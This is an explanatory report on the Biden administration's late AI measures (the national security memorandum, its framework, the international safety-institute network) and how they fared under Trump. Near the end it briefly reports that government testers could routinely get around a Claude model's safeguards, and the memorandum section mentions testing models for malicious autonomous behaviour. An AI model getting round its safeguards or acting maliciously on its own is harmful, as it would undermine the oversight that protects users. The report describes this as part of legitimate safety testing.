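# The Biden administration's late AI measures, October 2024 to January 2025, and what became of them

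## What an outgoing president can leave in place, and how a successor can undo it

In the last three months of his term, President Joe Biden and his agencies took several measures on artificial intelligence (AI). On 24 October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum on how US defence and intelligence agencies should adopt, test and protect AI. In November, his administration convened an international network of government AI testing bodies in San Francisco. *Out with a Bang*, by the law firm Mintz, describes three more actions from Biden's final week: a worldwide licensing rule for exports of AI chips and some AI models, an order on building data centres on federal land, and an order on cybersecurity.

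Donald Trump, who had won the election of 5 November, took office on 20 January 2025 with Republican majorities in both chambers of Congress. By the end of November 2026 his administration had replaced the memorandum and repealed the chip rule, while other measures had fared better. The difference is partly due to their legal form. A new president can cancel some kinds of measure with a signature, but needs an agency, other governments or Congress to undo the rest.

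### Executive Order 14110

Much of the later work began with *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. This one, printed in the Federal Register, set out eight principles, covering safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. It also gave agencies a long list of tasks, most with a deadline.

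The part that bound private companies rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Biden told the Commerce Department to require, within 90 days, regular reports from developers of the most powerful models. The reports had to cover training plans, who held the model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up a model), how developers protected those weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

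The government itself had other tasks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, had 270 days to write guidelines for testing models. The Energy Department had to build tools to test whether models could help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Commerce had to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Section 4.8 gave two of Biden's senior aides 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to submit a proposed national security memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI.

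Trump promised almost from the start to cancel the order, telling a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would do so on his first day back in office (The Washington Times, 2024). In July 2024 the Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its platform, calling the order "dangerous" and accusing it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. By then, agencies had used the order to issue guidance on the government's own high-risk uses of AI and a rule against discrimination by AI in health programmes (Defense One, 2024). Anyone drafting an AI measure after that summer knew that one of the two candidates had pledged to revoke the order behind it. However, the platform's short passage on AI named only the order and did not mention chip exports, model testing or military AI.

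### Six instruments, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

**Executive order.** A new president can revoke an executive order without Congress by signing another one. The change can take effect the same day, as it did when Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Rules and guidance that agencies have already issued under the revoked order stay in place until somebody withdraws them. Trump therefore told his advisers to review every action taken under Biden's order, in a separate order published that month (Federal Register, 2025).

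**Presidential memorandum.** A memorandum is legally no harder to undo. *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw 2025) explained that presidents are generally free to revoke, replace or amend their predecessors' memoranda without asking Congress. A successor can rescind all of a memorandum or only some provisions, and can do so through a new executive order. The usual first step is a policy review led by the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates defence and foreign policy. A president with other priorities can also leave the text alone and quietly tell agency heads to stop carrying it out. Any protection a national security memorandum has comes from habit, as administrations of different parties have tended to keep much of each other's national security policy (Shaw 2025).

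**Agency guidance.** Guidance sets out what an agency expects of other agencies or companies, but it lacks the full force of a regulation. The issuing agency can withdraw it on its own initiative or on the president's orders. This takes somewhat longer than a presidential signature because an official has to find the document, decide what should replace it and write the replacement.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, collects comments and then issues a final version with its reasons. An **interim final rule** takes effect when the agency issues it, and the agency collects comments afterwards. It binds companies as an ordinary rule does and stays in the Code of Federal Regulations until the agency publishes another rule to remove it, Congress cancels it or a court strikes it down.

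For most agencies, removing a rule is slow. Richard Revesz, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from January 2023 to January 2025, writes in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (2025) that rulemaking typically takes at least two years to reach a proposal and another year to reach a final rule. Export controls can change faster. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power to regulate exports of sensitive technology, mostly through the Commerce Department, and section 1762 exempts this work from the usual requirements for advance notice and comment. One practical reason is that months of warning would let foreign buyers stock up before a control took effect. The same section also bars most ordinary court challenges. An outgoing administration can therefore impose a chip control in its last week, and the next one can repeal it just as quickly.

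**International arrangement.** A president can set up a network of agencies with other governments by joint statement, without a treaty or a Senate vote. A successor can take the United States out just as informally, by announcing a withdrawal or no longer sending staff and money, which is about as easy as revoking an executive order. But the other governments can continue without the United States, so a new president who wants to end or change the arrangement has to persuade them.

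**Statute.** Only Congress can repeal an act of Congress. Both chambers must pass the repeal, which usually needs 60 votes in the 100-seat Senate to end debate. The president must then sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Biden's officials had one realistic chance to protect part of their AI policy this way. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, reported that committees in both chambers had approved bills giving the government's AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside NIST, a basis in law.

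### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 puts late rules at extra risk. Agencies must send each new rule to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, before it can take effect. Congress can then cancel the rule by a joint resolution of disapproval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024), members have 60 calendar days to introduce a resolution, not counting longer adjournments. After 20 days, 30 senators can force the resolution out of committee by petition. For 60 days of Senate session, a simple majority is enough to bring it to a final vote.

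If the resolution passes and the president signs it, the law treats the rule as though it had never been in force. The agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form" unless Congress specifically authorises it. Courts may not review what Congress does under the Act, as *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) pointed out.

In most years this power is nearly useless, because a president will veto attempts to overturn his own administration's rules. The look-back provision makes it matter after an election. If an agency submits a rule with fewer than 60 working days left in either chamber's session, the next Congress gets a full new review period, starting on the 15th working day of its session. The cut-off date depends on how many days Congress ends up meeting, so nobody can know it in advance. In July 2024 the Congressional Research Service estimated that it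 would be 1 August, but it turned out to be 16 August. The new Republican Congress could therefore vote by simple majority to overturn any rule that Biden's agencies had issued in his last five months.

The Act covers agencies' rules but not executive orders or presidential memoranda, which a new president can cancel alone. "Rule" is a broad term. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO applied it even to a press release in which Commerce announced that it would not enforce the chip rule. GAO has also counted Federal Reserve supervisory letters as rules, but not a draft on which NIST was still taking comments. Guidance that an agency never sent to Congress can therefore remain open to disapproval under the Act for years, because the review period opens only once GAO has called it a rule.

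### How rules from a president's last months have fared

Political scientists and lawyers call these late regulations midnight rules, and their number rises sharply before a handover. Miller and Perez, in *The Final Countdown*, estimated that economically significant rules from agencies under the president rise from about 4 a month to about 12. Brito and de Rugy (2009), in *Midnight Regulations and Regulatory Review*, argued that the tactic works because overturning a finished rule takes a new administration so much political effort.

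Congress has cancelled few late rules. It used the Congressional Review Act once before 2017, 16 times that year and three times in 2021, and 18 of those 20 rules came from an administration that had just left office. In 2025 it passed a record 22 resolutions. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026), co-written by Revesz, examines all 22. Thirteen cancelled rules that fell within the normal look-back window, and five of those rules were late only because of court deadlines. Biden's agencies issued more than 100 major rules in that window without court deadlines, and Congress cancelled two of them. Eighteen of the 22 resolutions concerned the environment and the other four finance or tax, so none affected the chip rule.

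The 2017 figures support the same conclusion. Congress cancelled 14 rules from Barack Obama's administration. Revesz's monthly counts show that the White House cleared 169 significant rules between October 2016 and Obama's last day. The rate was therefore below one in ten, even without counting rules from the earlier part of the look-back window.

These rates measure only survival in Congress. A rule that escapes disapproval can still be undone by a new rulemaking, or stay on the books while the agency ignores it. Revesz was also judging the work of his own office, which had screened rules for the risk of disapproval before releasing them, so the surviving rules were not a random sample.

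Earlier in the year, that office had pressed agencies to finish their most important rules by the end of April 2024, well ahead of the look-back window. The table gives Revesz's figures for when the office completed its reviews of significant final rules in the last four presidential terms that ended in a change of party.

| Final year of term | Rules cleared | January–April | May–September | October–20 January |
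|---|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2008 | 356 | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Obama, 2016 | 350 | 17% | 34% | 48% |
| Trump, 2020 | 371 | 19% | 36% | 45% |
| Biden, 2024 | 341 | 52% | 17% | 31% |

The office cleared 81 rules in April 2024 and 4 in May. All 81 had reached Congress by 2 August, two weeks before the window opened. Finishing early also let Biden's own lawyers defend the rules against the first court challenges. But the next administration could still try to undo them. In March 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would seek to repeal the core of Biden's environmental programme, and the federal appeals court in Washington paused several of the pending cases at the new administration's request.

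### Judging whether officials meant a measure to last

Three kinds of evidence help show whether Biden's officials meant an AI measure to outlast them: what they said about it, when they issued it, and which legal form they chose. All three suggest that officials meant the rules of April 2024 to last. Vicki Arroyo, an EPA official, said in February 2024 that her agency was hurrying its priority rules because it was aware of the risk from the Congressional Review Act. The dates of the rules support her account. In drafting them, agencies also made much more use of severability clauses, which keep the rest of a rule in force if a court strikes down one part.

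The evidence for the AI measures is more mixed, and each kind can mislead. Officials have reasons to call their work durable or bipartisan, so their remarks while drafting the measures are better evidence than those they made after their party lost the election.

A measure's late date proves little about why it was issued. A deadline set in 2023 can explain a 2024 document that had nothing to do with Trump. In the clearest example, Biden's aides owed him a draft of the national security memorandum by late July, and he signed the final text 12 days before the election, when he could not know who would succeed him. A 2012 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises on procedure, found that many midnight rules were "relatively routine matters", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Midnight Rulemaking*. Late rules are not always rushed,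 either. Public Citizen's *Shining a Light on the “Midnight Rule” Boogeyman* (2016) found that economically significant rules finished in the transitions of 2000 and 2008 had spent an average of 47 days in final White House review, against 48 days for rules finished at other times. The government had spent more than six years on a washing-machine standard that one congressman cited as rushed.

Legal form is a more reliable sign of whether an administration wants a measure to last, because more durable forms are harder to obtain. An administration that spends its last weeks lobbying for a statute gives up time and favours to make the policy last. An interim final rule is weaker evidence, since Commerce has also used that form for chip controls in years when no change of administration was near. The compliance date can be more informative. If companies must comply before inauguration day, they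 will already have spent money on complying and have less reason to want the rule repealed. A date in the spring gives the next administration time to cancel the rule first.

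## October 2024: the national security memorandum on AI

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024 to rising officers and intelligence officials at the National Defense University in Washington. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) called it the country's first strategy for using AI in national security and managing the risks. It was more than twice as long as any of Biden's other national security memoranda except one on critical infrastructure, and Shaw counted more than 80 tasks that it required of agencies. The same day, the White House issued a companion framework listing prohibited and high-impact uses of AI.

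### Origins and aims

Biden had ordered the memorandum a year earlier, in section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, to set policy on AI in national security systems. That term covers a range of defence and intelligence applications, according to Tech Policy Press' *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy*. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), held the evening before the launch, a senior official said the work had taken about a year. Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post dealing with military AI, said in Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) that the tasks and deadlines came out of several months of detailed discussion among agencies.

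Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that early Cold War strategy papers on nuclear weapons and space had inspired the memorandum's drafters. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* gives the example of NSC-68, a 1950 paper that recommended a massive arms build-up against the Soviet Union. But Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), an interview of 9 December, that the Pentagon had paid for much of the earlier technology, whereas private companies were paying for AI. Officials therefore had little control over what companies released, and much of the memorandum concerned how to get access to their systems.

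The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set three aims for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to use powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards; and to work with allies on international rules for the technology. The memorandum concentrated on frontier models, which it defined as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance.

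Most of the detailed orders served the first aim. For the second, Biden told the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to set up a working group on buying AI, and told agencies to share models and computing power where they could. For the third, he gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy on international norms and the Pentagon 150 days to study which allies it could develop AI systems with.

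### Testing frontier models

Biden made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for companies that wanted their models tested before or after release. A senior official on the press call described the memorandum as a "formal charter" for the institute. The institute already had voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their public release. The tests were to assess whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons, and whether it could behave maliciously on its own. In the same period, the institute had to publish guidance for developers on measuring these dangers and checking that safeguards worked. It also had to report its test findings to the president every year. If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public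 safety, the institute would tell the developer and recommend changes.

The order to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation", so no company had to take part. The institute also gained no power to stop a release. John Miller of ITI, a trade group for large technology companies, told Roll Call that the target was feasible because the institute was already working with developers. But he questioned how the two timelines would fit together, since the guidance on testing was due on the same day as the tests.

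Other agencies handled tests that required secret information:

- **Cyberattacks.** The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether models could help attackers.
- **Nuclear and radiological weapons.** The Energy Department had 120 days to seek a similar capability. By day 180 it had to be able to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Its staff were to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might bring out more dangerous abilities.
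- **Chemical and biological weapons.** The Energy and Homeland Security departments and the institute had 210 days to write a plan for classified tests. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons research.

All agencies that tested models had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The agency that wanted to use a system for national security work, rather than the institute, remained responsible for judging whether the system was suitable.

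### Espionage, immigration and the classified annex

CSIS pointed out that huge American spending on frontier models would be largely wasted if China could steal them cheaply. Biden gave the National Security Council staff and the Director of National Intelligence's office 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help agencies spot threats to AI companies and chipmakers. Intelligence agencies and several departments had 180 days to list the points where a foreign government could most plausibly disrupt the AI supply chain. Biden also told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of American companies, to consider whether a deal would expose model weights or training methods.

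In the speech, Sullivan described a stronger commitment than the public text contains. He said the memorandum made threats to the AI sector a top-tier intelligence priority, which would mean more money and staff, and directed officials to give developers timely warnings about hackers and spies. The public text orders the review and promises companies help from the government "as necessary". The rest may be in the classified annex. Officials said only that the annex mainly concerned threats from adversaries. Agencies had to report each year on their tasks under both the annex and the public text.

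Biden declared it a national security priority to let highly skilled foreigners in AI enter and work in the United States. The State, Defense and Homeland Security departments had to use "all available legal authorities" to attract them. Within 90 days, the national security adviser was to convene agencies to look for ways to speed up visas, including by narrowing the criteria for extra security review. Because these steps could work only within existing law, Sullivan also asked Congress for more green cards, or permanent residence permits, for science and engineering graduates.

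Government agencies had to revise their hiring policies and use faster security clearances where appropriate. A committee of senior AI officials would write common procedures for recruiting specialists.

The White House chief of staff's office also had to coordinate efforts to speed up permits for data centres and the power plants and lines to supply them. Sullivan thought the grid would need tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of additional clean power within a few years. Total US generating capacity was then about 1,250 gigawatts, according to CSIS. The president had little money or legal authority to build on that scale, so the memorandum mostly directed officials to coordinate.

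### The companion framework

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) covered all AI in national security systems, including older and simpler kinds. Other federal uses of AI came under guidance that the White House budget office had issued in March 2024. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text of the framework. It barred agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to:

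- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their legal rights, such as free expression;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex, disability or religion;
- infer a person's emotional state from data about them, without a lawful and justified reason such as supporting the health of consenting government staff;
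- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum;
- circulate intelligence reports based only on AI output without warning the reader;
- remove human beings from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

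Several of these bans are narrower than they appear. The bans on *unlawfully* suppressing speech and *unlawfully* disadvantaging people cover conduct that was already illegal. Agencies could still use AI to estimate casualties or write intelligence reports if they met the conditions. The bans on automated immigration decisions and on removing people from nuclear decisions have no such exceptions. Breaking Defense (2024) observed that officials were mainly regulating sensitive uses and rarely banning them.

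A use of AI counted as **high impact** if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety. The framework's examples, which department heads could add to, included identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and designing or handling sensitive nuclear, chemical or biological materials. Software that could spread or rewrite itself without human oversight was also on the list. A separate category covered AI that affected the government's own staff, for example in hiring, promotion or medical diagnosis. For autonomous weapons, the framework deferred to an existing Pentagon directive.

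Agencies had 180 days to start following a set of minimum practices before using any high-impact AI. They had to document its purpose, expected benefits and possible failures, and check the quality of the data behind it. They had to test it in realistic conditions, if possible with a reviewer from outside the development team, and look for unlawful bias. They also had to train operators on the system's limits and the danger of trusting it too readily, and make a named chain of people accountable for the decisions. After deployment, agencies had to keep monitoring the system. They were not supposed to use it if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. Agencies also had to tell government staff when AI had contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, let them appeal to a human.

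An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system, but not the prohibitions. The officer had to consult privacy or civil liberties officials, or other relevant staff, and explain in writing why compliance would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer could not delegate the decision, and had to report it to the department head and the national security adviser within three days.

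Sullivan argued that such rules would speed up adoption, because officials hesitate to use a system when they are unsure whether it is safe. He compared the rules to the safety standards that let early railways run faster trains. CSIS added that staff in large bureaucracies avoid new tools for fear of breaking rules they have never heard of. Both arguments are plausible, but neither Sullivan nor CSIS offered evidence from agencies already working under AI rules.

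### Objections

One criticism was that the national security agencies would be supervising themselves. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who had advised the National Security Council, argued that agencies working in secret have a particular need to justify their decisions. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, discussed her argument and noted that the memorandum did not appear to provide for outside oversight. The framework partly addressed this criticism by requiring departments to publish the number of waivers each year and oversight officials to make their annual reports public as far as secrecy allowed. But the public might learn only how many waivers an agency had granted, not which safeguards it had dropped or why.

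On the press call, Patrick Tucker of Defense One also raised privacy concerns, citing a new paper by Meredith Whittaker and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. By Tucker's account, they warned that commercial AI tools made too many errors for national security work, and that companies sometimes trained the tools on Americans' personal data bought from brokers. Officials replied that agencies would have to accredit systems before using them, that pilot projects would expose problems, and that a group of government lawyers was working on new legal questions. The officials also pointed to a separate draft rule to stop adversaries from buying such data. According to The Record's *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge*, officials largely sidestepped the questions.

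That judgement seems fair on the data question. The draft rule would restrict what foreign adversaries could buy, whereas Tucker had asked about the US government's own tools. The memorandum did order the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to review their policies on models trained on Americans' personal information or on commercially available data, but it set no deadline.

Some groups wanted binding rules for companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the memorandum as progress in its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), but urged the government to replace voluntary commitments with requirements. When a reporter asked about this, an official said that talks with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum dealt mainly with the government's own conduct. A memorandum is in any case poorly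 suited to regulating companies, because it is an instruction to agencies.

Jack Corrigan, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a different objection in DefenseScoop's *America goes all-in on Big AI*. He argued that Biden's officials had accepted the largest companies' view that the future lay in ever bigger models, which only a handful of firms could afford to build. Government support for those firms, he said, would strengthen their hold on the market and weaken their incentive to look for cheaper methods, while China, cut off from the best chips, had a strong incentive to look for them. He also thought that frontier models would be hard to run on the government's fragmented computer systems.

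The memorandum contained provisions for smaller organisations. GZERO Media (2024) pointed to its emphasis on research by small businesses, civil society groups and universities. The National Science Foundation was to keep sharing computing power and data with researchers who lacked them, and the working group on buying AI had to propose simpler procedures so that firms without experienced contracting teams could compete. In December, Buchanan defended the focus on frontier models, saying that the Pentagon had used older kinds of AI for years and now needed to keep up with more general systems.

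These replies answer only part of Corrigan's objection. The computing programme was an existing pilot, and the simpler procedures were recommendations that a separate council could decline to adopt. The memorandum provided no new money for either, because only Congress could do that.

### Deadlines

The table shows the main deadlines, with dates counted from 24 October 2024.

| Days | Date | Task | Relative to 20 January 2025 |
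|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 November 2024 | Set up the working group on buying AI | Before |
| 45 | 8 December 2024 | Chief AI officers of 11 agencies form a coordination group | Before |
| 60 | 23 December 2024 | Agencies appoint chief AI officers and governance boards (framework) | Before |
| 90 | 22 January 2025 | Review intelligence priorities; meet on faster visas; form the talent committee | After |
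| 120 | 21 February 2025 | NSA and Energy Department develop classified tests; State Department writes its strategy on norms | After |
| 150 | 23 March 2025 | NSA director issues minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems | After |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | AI Safety Institute tests two models and issues guidance; minimum practices begin (framework) | After |
| 210 | 22 May 2025 | Plan for classified chemical and biological tests; proposals on buying AI | After |
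| 270 | 21 July 2025 | First annual reports to the president | After |
| 365 | 24 October 2025 | Coordination group's first joint report | After |
| 540 | 17 April 2026 | Guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research | After |

The memorandum contains 30 deadlines counted from the day Biden signed it. Only two fell within his term, and each required officials to form a group. All the testing and nearly all the written policy were left to whoever won the election. If Biden had signed on 26 July, when his aides' draft was due, nine more deadlines would have passed before he left office, including those for the NSA's and the Energy Department's classified tests.

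### Whether officials meant it to last

Biden ordered the memorandum in 2023, so it was not a response to losing the election. A Harris administration would have inherited the same text and deadlines.

In the memorandum, Biden's officials planned well beyond one presidential term. Commerce was to build an "enduring capability" for testing models, and seven departments and agencies had to report on their progress every year for "at least the next 5 years", which would run into 2030. In the launch speech, Sullivan talked of preparing for 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond. He also told the officers and officials in the audience, most of whom would still be in government under the next president, that they would carry out the memorandum.

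Little in the memorandum would have hindered a president who wanted to drop it. It created no rights that anyone could enforce in court, and it depended on money from Congress. It also took its basic definitions from Executive Order 14110, which Trump had promised to cancel. Drafters mainly worried about a hostile successor could easily have copied those definitions into the memorandum.

The companion framework was even easier to change. The National Security Council's deputies committee, a group of senior officials from the main security departments, could amend it without a new presidential memorandum. According to CSIS, this simpler process was one reason for keeping the framework separate. Sullivan promised regular updates to keep pace with the technology. The next administration's deputies could use the same process to rewrite the list of prohibited uses.

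Officials' statements suggest they were confident of cross-party support. In October, Sullivan reported strong bipartisan signals from Congress about funding the memorandum's requirements. In his interview on 9 December, after Trump had won the election, Buchanan predicted "far more continuity than not continuity". He thought both parties wanted to build AI infrastructure in the United States, make systems safe, attract talent, use AI in national security and keep China behind. He called the AI Safety Institute "totally non-regulatory" and saw no reason why its voluntary testing should divide the parties. He expected more disagreement over how domestic agencies used AI.

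Buchanan had an obvious interest in describing his own work as bipartisan, particularly to the people about to inherit it, whom he offered to help. Still, his distinction between security and domestic policy matched the contents of the two main documents. His interviewer, Gregory Allen of CSIS, mentioned an earlier speaker's remark that the 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum were so different that two administrations might have written them, and Buchanan replied that the same people had written both.

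The evidence suggests that officials expected the memorandum to last because they thought any president would want most of it, and they do not seem to have designed it to survive one who did not.

### Forecasts of what Trump would keep

Before the election, observers disagreed about whether the memorandum would last. Daniel Castro of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation told Roll Call that because the memorandum came from Biden's executive order, a Trump administration would probably "just pull the plug". Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, saw agreement between the parties on threats such as AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Lowy Institute expected parts of the policy to survive whoever won, since both candidates wanted to move quickly on AI and stay ahead of China.

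Shaw, writing for the Institute for Law and AI in January 2025, reviewed the provisions by group. He thought those on bias and discrimination would be removed first, because Trump and his allies had campaigned against such policies and a new president could drop them without affecting the rest.

The measures against foreign threats seemed most likely to survive under Trump. The intelligence review, the work on supply chains and the closer screening of foreign investment fitted what he had done in his first term. Shaw expected him to keep or expand them, perhaps naming China openly, which Biden's text never did. He also expected Trump to keep pushing for new data centres and power plants but drop the preference for clean energy.

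The fate of the testing and risk-management provisions was harder to predict. Trump's orders of 2019 and 2020 had treated public trust as a way to speed up the adoption of AI. Biden's memorandum placed no obligations on private companies, and Shaw thought that most of these provisions might survive for that reason. The voluntary approach that the Future of Life Institute had criticised may therefore have improved their chances. But some conservatives thought that safety rules slowed innovation or helped large companies keep out competitors.

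The future of the immigration measures was the most uncertain. Shaw expected Trump to keep the measures for recruiting and training government staff, but Trump's advisers were openly split over visas for skilled foreigners. Elon Musk and the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan supported the visas, while Stephen Miller, the incoming homeland security adviser, had promoted cutting them during Trump's first term.

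Shaw qualified the whole forecast by cautioning that, even if Trump agreed with most of the memorandum, his staff might find it easier to repeal all of it and write replacements where needed than to go through it clause by clause. Trump replaced the whole memorandum in June 2026.

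## November and December 2024: the network of safety institutes and the attempt at a statute

Two efforts to strengthen the US AI Safety Institute were already under way when Trump won the election. The institute was about to chair a new international network of government testing bodies, and members of Congress from both parties wanted to write the institute into law before the session ended in early January. The network met on schedule, but Congress adjourned without passing such a bill.

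### The meeting in San Francisco

The Commerce and State departments hosted the network's first meeting on 20 and 21 November at the Presidio, a former military base. NIST (2024) listed ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. The US institute became the first chair. Hundreds of people from governments, companies and universities attended, according to Government Technology's *Nations Discuss AI, Ahead of New Presidential Administration*.

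The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself in its mission statement as a forum for technical experts and chose four areas of work: research, testing, shared guidance on interpreting test results, and helping countries at all levels of development take part. The commitments were loose. Members said what they "plan" to do, and each of the four paragraphs contains the phrase "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

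The network also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and voices used for fraud or sexual abuse. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) pledged $3.8 million, the Knight Foundation $3 million, South Korea $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia's science agency about $1.4 million a year. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists finance, added $1 million, and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, added $250,000. The pledges total about $11.3 million, counting one year of the Korean and Australian money. The American pledge also covered general work on safe AI in countries that receive US aid, so the amount for synthetic content was smaller than the announced total.

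The members' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) listed six qualities that a good assessment should have. It should be:

- **actionable**, so that the results can guide decisions about safeguards, for example by comparing the estimated risk with a limit set in advance;
- **transparent** about methods and results, as far as security and commercial secrecy allow;
- **comprehensive**, covering a broad range of real-world harms and the effects of wide adoption;
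- **multistakeholder**, with contributions from companies, academics, civil society and several scientific disciplines;
- **iterative**, with repeated checks before and after release;
- **reproducible**, so that outside evaluators can repeat the work.

The statement set no threshold for unacceptable risk, and each member remained free to carry out and apply assessments in its own way. The European Commission said its AI Office had coordinated the document with the United Kingdom; the United States did not lead the drafting.

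NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* introduced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute would chair. Its first members came from the Pentagon (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to work together to develop new tests and carry out risk assessments and red-teaming in fields such as cybersecurity and nuclear, chemical and biological security.

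NIST presented the taskforce as a way of carrying out the October memorandum, which had divided classified testing among several of the same agencies. The taskforce gave their specialists a standing group within a month of the memorandum, well before any of its testing deadlines. It continued after the Biden administration ended, and NIST reported in May 2026 that more than ten agencies were taking part.

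### The first joint test

In October and November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, to find out whether they could agree on a result. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise as a study of the joint testing process, not a search for new safety findings. The teams used three public benchmarks, or standard sets of questions, and knew that at least two had become too easy to separate good models from one another.

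The first, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three teams included eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain of thought. The second, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension. It includes questions that the passage does not answer, which show how readily a model makes up an answer. Its F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer the model gave) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

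| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, chain of thought, detailed instructions |

On GSM8K, Singapore's first result was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the text and to limits on the length of the reasoning. Once they aligned these settings, the gap almost disappeared.

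The gap of more than nine points on SQuAD 2.0 arose because the teams had deliberately written different prompts, and the Americans had spent extra time improving theirs. How much effort testers should put into a prompt depends on the purpose of the test. Someone checking whether a model could help build a weapon wants to know the most it can do, while someone checking a customer-service tool wants to know how it performs in ordinary use. The experiment cannot show how much each choice contributed to the gap, because the American prompt differed from the British one in two ways, and Singapore's also included examples.

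Only the US team ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team gave its reasoning examples in English for every question, which may have added to the gap. Members agreed that native speakers could help design fairer tests, which is a practical reason to have Kenya in the network.

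The results provide almost no evidence about whether Llama was dangerous. The joint exercise dealt with a preliminary problem, which was whether governments can rely on each other's test scores. If three competent teams can score the same model at 73, 78 and 83, a government needs to know how another government's team obtained its figure before relying on it. A separate British and American test from the same week was closer to the institutes' main purpose. The two institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and found that testers could "routinely" get around its safeguards, TIME reported.

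### Whether the network was meant to work without Washington

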